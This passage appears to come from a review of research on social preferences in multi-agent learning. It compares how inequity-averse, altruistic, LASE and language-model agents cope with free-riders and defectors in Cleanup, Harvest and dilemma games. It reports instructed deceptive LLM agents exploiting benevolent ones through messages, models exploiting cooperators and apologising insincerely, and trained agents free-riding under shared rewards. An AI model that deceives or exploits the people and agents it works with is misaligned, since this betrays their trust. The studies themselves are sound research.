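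Punishment would also deter less if the punisher had to give up more reward for each point it took from the target. A fine of 50 outweighs anything an agent could gain from stripping a small patch, while a fine of 3 offsets the gain from only three apples. To take 50 from a target at the 1-to-3 ratio, the punisher would have to give up about 17, and the group would lose 67 instead of 51. Several punishers could share the loss, as in Fehr and Schmidt's model, but then one inequity-averse agent would no longer be enough.

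### Replications and later tests

Later results partly confirm the findings for Cleanup and are much less favorable for Harvest. The table gives collective returns for a whole episode. Wei and colleagues reported averages per time step, so their returns are multiplied by 1,000 steps.

| Study | Game | Agents | Selfish learners | Inequity-averse agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaques and colleagues | Cleanup | 5 | 89 | 275 |
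| Jaques and colleagues | Harvest | 5 | 485 | 750 |
| Wei and colleagues | Cleanup | 2 | 120 | 140 |
| Wei and colleagues | Harvest | 2 | 490 | 430 |
| Mohamed and colleagues | Cleanup | 3 | 373 | 820 |
| Mohamed and colleagues | Cleanup | 5 | 248 | 964 |
| Mohamed and colleagues | Cleanup | 7 | 313 | 345 |
| Mohamed and colleagues | Harvest | 7 | 211 | −1,935 |

Jaques and colleagues took the scores for inequity-averse agents from Hughes and colleagues and compared them with those of selfish learners they had trained themselves with different settings, so the first two rows are not a replication. They also do not separate α from β. They released an open-source version of both games, which made the games easier to study.

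Jaques and colleagues also point out that a high collective return in Harvest can be misleading. Sometimes one agent fails to learn to collect apples, and the return is then very high because one fewer agent depletes the patches. They discarded such runs, and say that Hughes and colleagues did the same. The Harvest scores in the second row therefore cover only groups in which every agent learned to collect apples.

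Mohamed and colleagues rebuilt the inequity-averse agent with a different learning algorithm, PPO. Their results support the original finding for Cleanup in groups of three and five. The tuned agents in groups of three and seven had α = 0, which fits the finding that aversion to being behind doesn't help in this game.

With seven agents, however, the inequity-averse agents' advantage over selfish learners almost disappeared. The estimates are imprecise (95% intervals of about ±300 for the inequity-averse agents and ±190 for the selfish ones), but the inequity-averse agents clearly did worse than in groups of five. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that in a larger group, each agent has more others it can fall behind. This alone cannot explain the drop in Cleanup, since agents with α = 0 incur no penalty for being behind.

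Wei and colleagues found only a small gain in Cleanup, and the results varied widely between runs. Both kinds of agent fined often at the start of training, when they acted at random, and soon learned not to. In Harvest, the inequity-averse pair depleted the apples just as the selfish pair did and earned slightly less, though this comparison used a single random seed. Wei and colleagues say their inequity-averse agents compared rewards from the previous time step. If the agents did not use longer-lasting traces, they had less information about who was ahead than those of Hughes and colleagues.

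The collapse in Mohamed and colleagues' Harvest is the most serious challenge to fines as a defense. All seven agents shared the same preference, so a fined agent could have a reason to fine others in return. A fined selfish learner has no such reason, which may be why a single averse agent among four selfish ones did so well in the original study. Aversion to being behind may therefore work best when few agents have it, while aversion to being ahead needs to be common.

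But retaliation may not be the whole explanation. An altruistic design from Mohamed and colleagues averaged −1,604 in the same game, although altruists have no motive to fine anyone. With nine agents, the inequity-averse group fell to −12,818, and several altruistic designs also ended far below zero. Averages like these can result from a few runs in which agents fail to learn to stop firing, whatever their preferences.

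None of these three later studies reports how inequity-averse agents perform alongside a committed free-rider. The closest test is still the original one in Harvest, with one inequity-averse agent and four selfish learners that could change their behavior in response to fines.

A free-rider with a fixed policy would keep overharvesting. As each fine faded from its reward trace, it would regain its lead, and the inequity-averse agent would again have a reason to fire. Ten hits in an episode would reduce the group's reward by 510, more than the 485 that Jaques and colleagues' selfish learners earned in total.

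## Altruistic learning agents among selfish ones

An altruist usually loses by fining a free-rider, so in Cleanup it is more likely to do the free-rider's share of the work. Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, trained one altruist with three selfish learners. Their version of Cleanup has a small 8 × 8 map and no beams, so agents clean by walking onto the waste and cannot fine anyone. The altruist's training reward was the collective return, which corresponds to w = 1.

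After 30,000 episodes, the altruist did all the cleaning and earned nothing, while the three selfish agents ate the apples. The group still did much better than four selfish learners, who earned almost nothing because they learned not to clean.

At w = 1, the altruist values an apple equally whoever eats it. As long as three other agents are picking apples, it adds more to the total by cleaning the river than by joining them. The selfish agents then have even less reason to clean, because the river stays clean without them. A less altruistic agent might have kept something for itself, since at w = 0.5 it would clean only if the others gained at least two apples for each one it passed up. Kong and colleagues did not test lower weights.

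The free-riders exploit this altruist badly, but it loses almost nothing compared with universal defection, where it would have earned close to zero too. Its sacrifice is also not always necessary. In Wei and colleagues' two-agent Cleanup, one of the two selfish learners did the cleaning in every run.

### Paying others to clean

Kong and colleagues propose an alternative called LASE (Learning to balance Altruism and Self-interest based on Empathy). A LASE agent gives part of its reward to the agents whose actions helped it. At each time step, it works out a separate gift for each co-player:

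1. It estimates its own expected future reward, given what it sees and what every agent has just done. This estimate is called a Q-value.
2. It predicts how likely the co-player was to take each possible action. It cannot see what the co-player sees, so it converts its own view of the map into a guess at the co-player's view.
3. It calculates the average Q-value over those predicted actions, holding everyone else's actions fixed. This is the baseline.
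4. It subtracts the baseline from the Q-value of what the co-player actually did, and divides the result by n − 1 times the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values the co-player could have brought about.
5. If the result is positive, it gives the co-player that fraction of its current reward. If the result is negative, it gives nothing.

Suppose a LASE agent in a group of four expects a future reward of 10 if a co-player cleans, 6 if it stands still and 4 if it eats an apple. It predicts these actions with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%, so the baseline is 5.8. If the co-player cleans, the LASE agent gives it a share of (10 − 5.8)/(3 × 6) = 0.23, or 23% of the LASE agent's reward. If the co-player eats the apple, the result is negative, so the co-player receives nothing. No co-player can receive more than a third.

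The rule rewards help that exceeds expectations, so reliable cooperators could receive small gifts or none. If the LASE agent were certain that the co-player would clean, the baseline would be 10 and the gift would be zero. In practice, its predictions were not that accurate. In Cleanup groups of four LASE agents, each agent gave away about 35% of its reward late in training, compared with 46% in a version that treated all of a co-player's actions as equally likely.

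When one LASE agent joined three selfish learners, the group's return was similar to that of the group with the altruist, but one of the selfish agents did the cleaning. The LASE agent's gifts made cleaning worthwhile for that agent, and the LASE agent ate apples with the other two. Unlike a fine, a gift destroys no reward, since the recipient gains exactly what the giver loses.

Kong and colleagues also placed a LASE agent with three agents that followed fixed rules. One always cleaned, one always went for apples and one acted at random. The LASE agent gave more to the cleaner than to the apple-eater. This limits the gifts a free-rider can get from it, but the free-rider can still eat the apples that grow. The test was also easy because the fixed cleaner kept working, so the LASE agent never had to choose between cleaning for free-riders and going without apples. The altruist ended up with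 nothing in that situation.

### Whether the comparison is fair

The LASE agent could transfer reward and the altruist could not, so the experiment changed two things at once. A gift becomes part of the recipient's training reward, so it can teach a selfish learner to clean, whereas an altruist's concern for others changes only its own behavior.

A LASE agent learns to maximize the reward it has left after giving and receiving gifts, and a formula sets the gifts. It puts no weight on others' reward, so it is also not altruistic in that sense, and is closer to a selfish learner with a built-in rule for rewarding helpers.

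An altruist that could also make gifts might do just as well. At w = 1, it would be indifferent to the gift itself, because the unit it gives up counts as much as the unit the recipient gains. It would therefore be willing to give a selfish agent gifts in exchange for cleaning whenever this increased the total number of apples. It would have to eat some apples first, since an agent that only cleans has nothing to give. A fairer test would include an altruist that can make gifts and a selfish agent that gives away a fixed share whatever the others do. Comparing LASE with this selfish agent would show whether it matters that LASE directs its gifts to those who help.

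The altruist had one advantage in the comparison, access to everyone's rewards during training. LASE uses only its own rewards and observations and the other agents' actions. But it works only if the environment allows transfers and co-players learn from those transfers, so it could not induce a free-rider with a fixed policy to clean.

### Populations that choose their partners

In Cleanup, an altruist cannot avoid the free-riders in its group. In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024), agents could choose whom to play with. The populations had 16 agents of nine types, with each type trained on a different reward.

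| Type | Reward used in training |
|---|---|
| Selfish | own payoff |
| Utilitarian | own payoff + partner's payoff |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting against a partner who cooperated last time, otherwise 0 |
| Equality | 1 − (difference between the two payoffs)/(their sum) |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 |
| Anti-utilitarian | −(own payoff + partner's payoff) |
| Malicious deontological | 5 for defecting against a partner who cooperated last time, otherwise 0 |
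| Inequality | (difference between the two payoffs)/(their sum) |
| Aggression | 5 for defecting, otherwise 0 |

Each population had eight agents of one type and one of each other type. In each of 30,000 episodes, every agent saw the others' last actions, picked a partner and played one round of a prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperated got 3 each, and two who defected got 1 each. If only one defected, the defector got 4 and the cooperator got 0.

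Agents with prosocial rewards generally earned less in the game than selfish and antisocial ones, and the deontological agents earned least of all. Their norm was meant to produce conditional cooperation, but it penalizes only defection against cooperators. When paired with a defector, they get a reward of 0 whatever they do, so they have no reason to defect in return. In populations where they were the majority, they learned to cooperate almost all the time.

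These cooperators also learned to seek out aggressive and anti-utilitarian partners. An agent cannot break this norm with a partner who has just defected, so choosing defectors was the safest way to avoid the penalty. The defectors earned especially high payoffs, so partner choice worsened the exploitation of these cooperators, although it might have protected them.

In populations where most agents were selfish, Tennant and colleagues expected the selfish agents to pick deontological and kind partners, who are easy to exploit. Utilitarian agents and agents that valued inequality turned out to be relatively popular too, probably because both had learned to cooperate with defectors. An agent that values inequality can learn this because being exploited is as good for it as exploiting someone.

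### Valuing the total or valuing equality

The utilitarian and equality agents both have prosocial rewards, but they respond to a defector in opposite ways. The table shows their rewards for each outcome and the utility of an inequity-averse agent (α = 1, β = 0.8), which Tennant and colleagues did not test.

| Agent's move | Partner's move | Own payoff | Utilitarian | Equality | Inequity-averse |
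|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The utilitarian is an altruist with w = 1, and cooperating raises its reward by 2 whatever its partner does. The equality agent does best by making the same move as its partner.

A selfish agent benefits from cooperating only if this makes its partners more likely to cooperate. In this game, cooperating lowers its payoff by 1 unit and a partner's cooperation raises it by 3, so it should cooperate if doing so raises the chance of a partner's cooperation by more than 1/3. Utilitarian partners are likely to cooperate whatever the selfish agent does, so it does better by defecting. It can do better by cooperating when its partners match its moves.

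The results fit this reasoning. In the population with an equality majority, the selfish agent cooperated nearly 40% of the time, more than in any other population. With a utilitarian majority, it cooperated at first, but its cooperation fell to about 10% in the second half of training. In most other populations, it learned to defect almost all the time.

Yet the utilitarian majority produced more cooperation overall. By the end, about 70% of all agents cooperated in the populations with a utilitarian or kindness majority, compared with about 60% with a deontological majority and fewer still with an equality majority. Equality agents get the same reward from mutual defection as from mutual cooperation, and their population reached equal payoffs through each about equally often. They cooperated only about 40% of the time, so the selfish agent may simply have learned to roughly match that rate.

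This weakness comes from leaving the agent's own payoff out of its reward. The inequity-averse agent in the last column also prefers to match its partner, but it values mutual cooperation at 3 and mutual defection at 1. A majority of such agents might influence selfish agents in the same way and cooperate more among themselves, although they could still get stuck in mutual defection.

### Language models paired with defectors

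Language-model agents usually have no explicit weight on others' reward, and their choices depend on their training and instructions. Researchers can still compare how often a model cooperates with a cooperator and with a defector. In a public goods game, an unconditional altruist would cooperate equally often with both.

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) paired nine models with partners who always cooperated or always defected. In a two-player public goods game, it compared a neutral description with several business scenarios. In one, two companies could both fund a facility that makes their products safe for the environment. In another, two business partners had signed a contract to report and pool their earnings honestly. The table shows the average percentage that five of the models contributed, first with a cooperator and then with a defector.

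| Model | Neutral description | Environmental scenario | Contract scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 91 → 7 | 97 → 36 | 98 → 90 |
| GPT-4o | 61 → 8 | 99 → 91 | 100 → 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42 → 31 | 99 → 97 | 100 → 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60 → 4 | 86 → 8 | 100 → 82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 → 0 | 88 → 28 | 100 → 10 |

Under the neutral description, three of the five models contributed far less to a defector, while GPT-4o-mini adjusted only a little and DeepSeek-R1 never contributed. The scenarios often weakened or removed this protection. In the contract scenario, GPT-4o contributed 99% to a defector even when low earnings would have bankrupted it. Such contributions need not reflect altruism toward the defector, since a model may be keeping its promise or, in the environmental scenario, protecting third parties.

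Later models adjust sharply to their partner's moves when the game is described neutrally. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in ten-round cooperation games and measured how often each cooperated given its partner's previous move.

| Model | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
|---|---|---|
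| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

The first four models withdraw almost completely after one defection, so a partner that always defects would gain little from them. The two small GPT-5 models are just as hard to exploit, but only because they rarely cooperate. These rates combine several games and many kinds of partners, and the larger models played each combination only once.

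Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more after its opponent defected than after its opponent cooperated. Backmann and colleagues found a stronger effect in their neutral prisoner's dilemma, where GPT-4o-mini cooperated 5% of the time with a cooperator and 50% with a defector. In the standard prisoner's dilemma that Affonso used, an altruist who puts a weight between 1/4 and 2/3 on the other player's payoff would defect against cooperators and cooperate with defectors, like Salahshour and Couzin's "conditional defectors", although Affonso writes that the pattern matches no known strategy. Altruism is at best a partial explanation, because Llama defected most of the time in both situations.

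In other experiments, recent models also changed how much they cooperated by a large amount depending on their partner. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated in 91.2% of rounds with a generous scripted partner and 17.7% with an extortionate one. The extortionate partner cooperated just enough to encourage the models to cooperate. In the last round, when the partner could no longer retaliate, Claude always cooperated with generous partners and GPT-5.2 always defected, so the same model can protect itself from exploitation and still exploit a cooperator.

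*Not a Monolith* (2026) tested strategies that models wrote as code. DeepSeek V4 Pro's cooperative strategies always cooperated with one another but did so only 37% of the time with aggressive ones.

A model's messages to its partner can be a poor guide to whether it will withdraw cooperation. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, told pairs of identical models the outcome of a previous round, let them apologize and then asked for their next move. The four models were Mistral Large 3, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Mistral apologized after its partner exploited it, but then defected even when the partner cooperated.

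Such results may not hold for a model's next version. Affonso found that cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, while Google's Flash models became much more cooperative.

### Language models in groups with free-riders

A model that withdraws in a pair affects only the defector, but in a group it also has to decide whether its contribution still does any good.

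*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) studied a game in which six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If total contributions fall short of 120, all players may lose whatever they have kept. Each model played with five scripted players who never contributed, which made the target impossible to reach. After six or seven rounds, the history of play was enough to show this. The table compares these games with games among six copies of the same model.

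| Model | Units given, with copies of itself | Units given beside five free-riders, while the target seemed reachable | Units given after it was out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 7.7 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.9 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 13.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.4 | 17.8 | 12.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 35.1 | 19.6 | 11.1 |

The first three models gave less than usual and stopped almost entirely once the target was out of reach. Early contributions made sense for a model that did not yet know what its partners would do. Qwen gave more in total than it did among copies of itself, and both Qwen and Grok kept giving when their contributions could no longer help anyone. Altruism cannot explain these late contributions, because an altruist gives only if somebody benefits. The prompt did not show the running total, so arithmetic errors may partly explain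 them.

Other models also free-rode on Grok's generosity. When Huynh and colleagues mixed two models in a group, most gave less as the number of Grok players rose, and GPT-5.6 Luna gave only 10.5 units when the other five players were Grok. Grok earned less than every other model it shared a group with. Groups of six Qwen players reached the target in only 2% of games, but replacing one of them with Grok let the group reach it in most games. Like the altruist in Cleanup, Grok helped the group by giving up some of its own reward.

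In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) put a free-rider among cooperators in a simplified four-player version of Cleanup, where every agent either cleaned or harvested each round. All agents were copies of a small model, Gemma 3 12B, with different instructions. Benevolent agents were told not to take advantage of others, neutral agents to maximize their own payoff, and deceptive agents to mislead others for their own benefit. The table gives average payoffs per round for one such agent among three benevolent ones.

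| Lone agent | Messages allowed | Lone agent earns | Each benevolent agent earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | No | 4.03 | 1.72 | 9.19 |
| Neutral | Yes | 1.50 | 2.39 | 8.67 |
| Deceptive | No | 3.76 | 2.14 | 10.18 |
| Deceptive | Yes | 7.13 | 1.38 | 11.27 |

Without messages, the benevolent agents earned about half as much as a selfish or deceptive newcomer. With messages, they earned more than a selfish newcomer, but a deceptive one earned five times as much as they did. In a two-player prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a cooperator can stop cooperating with the partner that deceived it. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used the payoffs from that game to simulate selection among the three types, and deceptive agents died out when messages were allowed.

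## What each preference costs a group without free-riders

A preference that protects an agent from free-riders also affects how it behaves when there are none. The cost of a preference is the share of the best attainable collective return that a group loses when every member has that preference:

cost = (best attainable return − return the group reaches) / best attainable return

In the four-player public goods game, the group's highest possible return is 128. If everyone defects, the return is 80, which is 37.5% less. Four altruists with w of at least 0.5 all contribute, so they lose nothing. Four inequity-averse agents with α = 1 and β = 0.8 also reach 128 if they expect one another to contribute, but they stay at 80 if they expect one another to defect.

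A group with social preferences can come close to the best possible outcome and still do worse than it would without them. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2020), which studies traffic on congested networks, uses the price of anarchy to compare an outcome with the best possible one and the perversity index to compare it with what entirely selfish drivers would reach. The difference between the two measures matters most when selfish agents already come close to the optimum.

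### Pairs in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, an inequity-averse agent minds the gap of 5 between a defector and a cooperator, so its utilities are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | −5α |
| Agent defects | 5 − 5β | 1 |

An inequity-averse agent that expects its partner to cooperate also cooperates if β is at least 0.4. If it expects its partner to defect, it defects too, because cooperating would lower its reward and put it behind. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium whatever the values of α and β. Altruists with w above 2/3 avoid this problem because they cooperate whatever they expect their partner to do.

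| Both agents have | Where they can settle | Collective return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| w below 1/4 | Both defect | 2 | 67% |
| w between 1/4 and 2/3 | One cooperates, one defects | 5 | 17% |
| w above 2/3 | Both cooperate | 6 | 0% |
| β below 0.4 | Both defect | 2 | 67% |
| β above 0.4 | Both cooperate or both defect | 6 or 2 | 0% or 67% |

Which of the two outcomes in the last row occurs depends partly on α. An agent with β above 0.4 cooperates if it thinks its partner will cooperate with a probability of at least

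(1 + 5α) / (5α + 5β − 1).

At β = 0.8, this threshold is 33% for an agent with α = 0, 75% at α = 1 and 93% at α = 5. If each agent's starting belief is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, two agents with α = 0 have a 44% chance of both starting above the threshold and an 11% chance of both starting below it. At α = 1, those chances are 6% and 56%, the same as for the selfish pair in the stag hunt where hunting alone has a payoff of −2. So the α that makes an agent willing to punish free-riders also makes it harder for a group of such agents to start cooperating.

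Repetition can help, because agents can make their cooperation depend on what happened before. Alger and Weibull (2017), in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, study pairs who use "grim trigger", which means cooperating until someone defects, then defecting forever. One of their examples is this game with all payoffs doubled. A selfish pair can sustain cooperation if the discount factor, the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now, is at least 0.5. With w = 0.2, a discount factor of 0.37 is enough, because a mild altruist gains less from exploiting its partner. But with w between 1/4 and 2/3, grim trigger fails at any discount factor. Such altruists would rather cooperate with a defector than defect too, so neither believes the other's threat to defect.

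The failure is specific to that threat, and Alger and Weibull do not analyze other strategies. Two altruists with w = 0.5 could agree that after a defection, the offender cooperates from then on while the other defects. The offender would accept this punishment because it gives a utility of 2.5 per round, compared with 1.5 if it also defected. Mutual cooperation gives 4.5, so the threat deters defection with a discount factor of only 0.2. But the agents would have to know which punishment applies, and learners might never find it.

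Inequity-averse pairs don't face this obstacle with grim trigger, since they always prefer to defect against a defector. A β of 0.3 is too low for cooperation in a single round, but they can sustain cooperation over repeated rounds with a discount factor of 0.2. They can also defect in every round, as a selfish pair can.

### When agents match each other's overuse

Inequity aversion can also make a group do worse than selfish agents would. In Apt and Schäfer's resource game, each agent earns the fraction it takes times the fraction left over. Two agents do best by taking a quarter each, for a collective return of 0.25. Selfish agents take a third each and get 0.222 together, 11% less than the best return. Two altruists with w = 0.5 take 0.286 each and get 0.245 together, 2% less.

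Two inequity-averse agents with α = 1 and β = 0.8 can settle on any equal amount from 1/7 to 2/5. This range includes 1/4 each, so their cost can be zero. At 2/5 each, they take 80% of the resource and their combined payoff is 0.16. That is a cost of 36%, and the payoff is 28% lower than the selfish pair's.

Neither agent will cut back alone, even though doing so would raise its reward. If one takes 0.39 instead of 0.40, its reward rises from 0.0800 to 0.0819, but its partner's rises to 0.0840. The agent is now 0.0021 behind, so its utility falls to 0.0798. Inequity aversion doesn't discourage overuse when both agents take too much, because their payoffs are equal. Agents that learn by trial and error could easily get stuck overusing the resource if both start out taking too much.

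### Altruists who do worse than selfish agents

Altruism has a similar problem. Hill and colleagues study large populations in which everyone plays a two-action game with everyone else, and altruists choose whatever raises the average payoff. In their example, two cooperators get 21 each and two defectors get 20 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 22 and the cooperator gets 1. Selfish agents all defect and get 20 each, only about 5% below the best attainable average.

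An altruist that switches from defecting to cooperating has two very different effects, depending on whom it meets:

- With a cooperator, it loses 1 and the other gains 20, so the total rises by 19.
- With a defector, it loses 19 and the other gains 2, so the total falls by 17.

Cooperating therefore raises the average payoff only if more than 17/36 (47%) of the population already cooperates. At exactly that share, one altruist's choice does not affect the average, so no altruist has a reason to switch and the population is in equilibrium. But the average payoff there is 16.0, the lowest it can be, which is 20% below what universal selfishness yields and 24% below the optimum.

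Hill and colleagues prove that altruists can do worse than a selfish population only in games where the average payoff is a convex function of the share who cooperate. This requires the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection to add up to more than the two payoffs when players choose differently. The sums are 41 and 23 in the example here. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 they are 4 and 5, so altruists cannot make that population worse off. There must also be enough altruists, at least 47% of the population in the example, because a smaller number would defect along with everyone else.

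Agents that adjust their behavior are unlikely to stay at the point with the 20% loss for long, although Hill and colleagues leave stability to future work. If slightly more than 47% cooperate, every altruist has a reason to cooperate, and the population moves toward an average of 21. If slightly fewer do, everyone moves toward defection and an average of 20. The more realistic danger is that altruists end up defecting, which is a 5% loss here, as it is for selfish agents.

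Inequity-averse agents can have this problem too. If agents with α = 1 and β = 0.8 compare their payoffs with those of whoever they are playing, they are indifferent when 72% of the population cooperates. The average payoff is then about 17, and a small change in either direction would again move the population away from that point. In the resource game, by contrast, an inequity-averse agent loses utility by moving away from its partner's level, so the pair can remain in the bad state.

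### Lazy agents and noisy rewards

So far, every agent has known the payoffs. Learning agents have to discover how their actions affect the total, and team reward can make this difficult even though it trains them on what the designer wants to maximize.

Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, called one form of this difficulty the "lazy agent" problem. Suppose two soccer players learn from the number of goals their team scores, and one becomes the better shooter. When the weaker player shoots, the result is usually worse than if it had left the ball to its teammate, so it learns not to shoot, gets no practice and never improves. In general, once one agent has learned something useful, another agent's experiments can interfere and lower the team reward, which discourages the second agent from learning.

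A lazy agent can look like a free-rider because it contributes little and receives the full team reward. But it has no selfish motive, and punishing it may only discourage it further. Its laziness hurts the group only if it could have added something, so the group loses nothing when another agent can do all the useful work.

An agent also often gets credit or blame for things it did not do. Most of a team reward comes from other agents, whose actions the agent may not see, and it can mistake their successes for its own. Du and colleagues add that learners have trouble distinguishing a teammate's experiments from random events in the environment.

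This problem grows with the altruism weight w and the number of agents n. If all agents' rewards vary independently and by similar amounts, the variance of an altruist's training reward is 1 + (n − 1)w² times that of a selfish learner. With five agents, the ratio is 2 at w = 0.5 and 5 at w = 1. An altruist therefore needs roughly that many times as much experience as a selfish learner to detect an effect on its own reward. Inequity-averse agents have a similar problem, because their penalties also depend on what others earn.

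Sunehag and colleagues reduced the difficulty without changing the reward. Their network learns to estimate the team's future reward as a sum of parts, one for each agent, and each part depends only on what that agent observes and does. Each agent then chooses the action that maximizes its own part. In two-player maze tasks, this worked much better than training each agent separately on the team reward or treating both as a single agent. Sharing network weights between agents also helped prevent laziness, since whatever one agent learns becomes available to the others. These results suggest that some of the difficulty with team reward comes from the training method rather than from altruism itself.

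Lazy agents also appear among language models. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists free-riding under a shared reward as one of five recurring failures in multi-agent training. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) examined a system in which one agent plans how to solve a mathematics problem, another carries out the steps, and both get the same reward based on the final answer.

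To measure how much each agent contributed, they hid one of its messages from the model and checked how much the next message changed. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. After training, the agent that was supposed to do the reasoning had much less, and it often just summarized or copied the plan, or left its turn blank. Accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems was 75.0% before training and 74.4% after, a difference of only three problems. Training may not have done any harm, but it should have improved the score.

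The shared reward and the training method both contributed to laziness. The training method divided each conversation's learning signal by its number of turns. If a two-turn and a four-turn conversation led to the same correct answer, each turn in the shorter one counted twice as much. Training therefore favored short conversations, and conversations with a lazy agent tended to be short. Zhang and colleagues found that removing this division reduced laziness but did not eliminate it.

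Team reward can also work well. In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) gave each of four language-model agents a private number and asked the team for a sorted list of the numbers. The team succeeded if any agent submitted the correct list. Agents trained on a shared reward succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 13% for agents rewarded only for their own lists. Sending a number helps only the sender's teammates, so the individually rewarded agents learned to wait for others to send theirs first, and many never sent anything. Jha and colleagues compare this to a public goods game.

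In a second task, agents searched a maze of rooms for an exit that any of them could find alone. They did about equally well with shared and individual rewards, because agents that exchanged information also helped themselves.

Jha and colleagues avoided working out which agents deserved credit by giving every member of a team the same signal. For each problem, they ran eight separate teams and based each team's signal on how much better or worse it did than the average of the eight. This strengthens or weakens only the habits that distinguish successful teams from unsuccessful ones. The agents were also copies of one model, which makes it harder for one to become permanently lazy.

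Jha and colleagues rewarded the team for its best member's result, minus a small deduction for the amount of text the agents generated, which differs slightly from rewarding the team's sum or mean. They argue that an average would encourage each agent to solve the problem separately. They trained each design only once, on small models, and all the designs struggled when the team grew to 16. Still, a gap of 80 percentage points is strong evidence that team reward does not inevitably produce lazy agents.

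### Four preferences in Cleanup and Harvest

Wei and colleagues made the most direct comparison of how the preferences affect collective returns. They trained pairs of agents, with both agents in a pair having the same preference. Besides the selfish and inequity-averse pairs, they trained one pair on team reward and one on a combination of altruism and fairness. The table shows collective returns per 1,000 steps. As before, the cleaning beam in Cleanup fails half the time, and an equality of 1 means both agents earned the same.

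| Both agents' preference | Cleanup return | Runs in which both cleaned | Equality in Cleanup | Harvest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 120 | 0 of 10 | 0.34 | 490 |
| Team reward | 180 | 0 of 10 | 0.06 | 580 |
| Inequity aversion | 140 | 2 of 10 | 0.60 | 430 |
| Combined | 310 | 9 of 10 | 0.77 | 720 |

Nobody knows the best attainable return in these games, but it is at least as high as the best result in the table. In Cleanup, the return is therefore at least 42% below the best attainable for team reward, 55% for inequity aversion and 61% for selfish agents. In Harvest, it is at least 19% below for team reward, 40% for inequity aversion and 32% for selfish agents.

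A pair trained on team reward is rewarded only for the collective return, so it should prefer a return of 310 to one of 180. Its shortfall in Cleanup must therefore come from a failure to learn. In every run, one agent did all the cleaning and the other ate almost all the apples. The cleaner worked nearly as much as both agents in the combined pair together, but the group got only 0.64 apples per use of the cleaning beam, compared with 1.03 for the combined pair. Once the agents had divided the work this way, neither learned that they could do better by sharing it.

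Inequity aversion may itself have contributed to the inequity-averse pair's shortfall. An inequity-averse agent can get higher utility when both agents earn little than when both earn more but unequally. In Cleanup, the pair mostly divided the apples more evenly instead of cleaning more. In Harvest, the two agents' payoffs were nearly equal under all four preferences, so there was little inequality to correct.

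Fines, which were so harmful in Mohamed and colleagues' Harvest, don't explain the shortfall here, because these agents had stopped fining one another long before training ended.

The combined preference gives each agent the utility

(a × own^ρ + (1 − a) × other's^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where "own" and "other's" are future returns. Wei and colleagues set a to 0.3 in both games, and ρ to 0.2 in Cleanup and 0.6 in Harvest. At ρ = 1, the formula describes an ordinary altruist with w = 0.7/0.3 = 2.3. Lowering ρ makes unequal returns less attractive. Suppose a pair can earn a total of 200. At ρ = 0.2, an equal split gives each agent a utility of 100. If one agent gets everything, its own utility is only 0.5 and its partner's is 34. An ordinary altruist with the same a would have a utility of 60 if it got everything and 140 if its partner did, so it would prefer to work for a partner who took all the apples.

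Wei and colleagues varied the two parts separately. In Cleanup, putting more weight on the partner's return increased total cleaning. Lowering ρ hardly changed the total but divided the work and the apples more evenly. When the weight on the partner was extremely high, one agent again did most of the work. In Harvest, altruism was enough to stop the depletion, and fairness helped only when it was very strong.

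These results support combining the two preferences, but the experiment changed other things too. The combined agents looked ahead to future returns, while the inequity-averse agents compared rewards from the previous step. The advantage was also smaller in ordinary Cleanup, where the cleaning beam always works. There, both agents cleaned in six of ten runs with the combined preference and in three of ten with inequity aversion.

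Wei and colleagues list their agents' tendency not to punish free-riders as a limitation. This follows from the formula, in which an agent's utility never rises when the other agent's return falls. A combined agent therefore has no direct motive to fine anyone. The researchers did not test a combined agent alongside a free-rider.

### Agents with unequal roles

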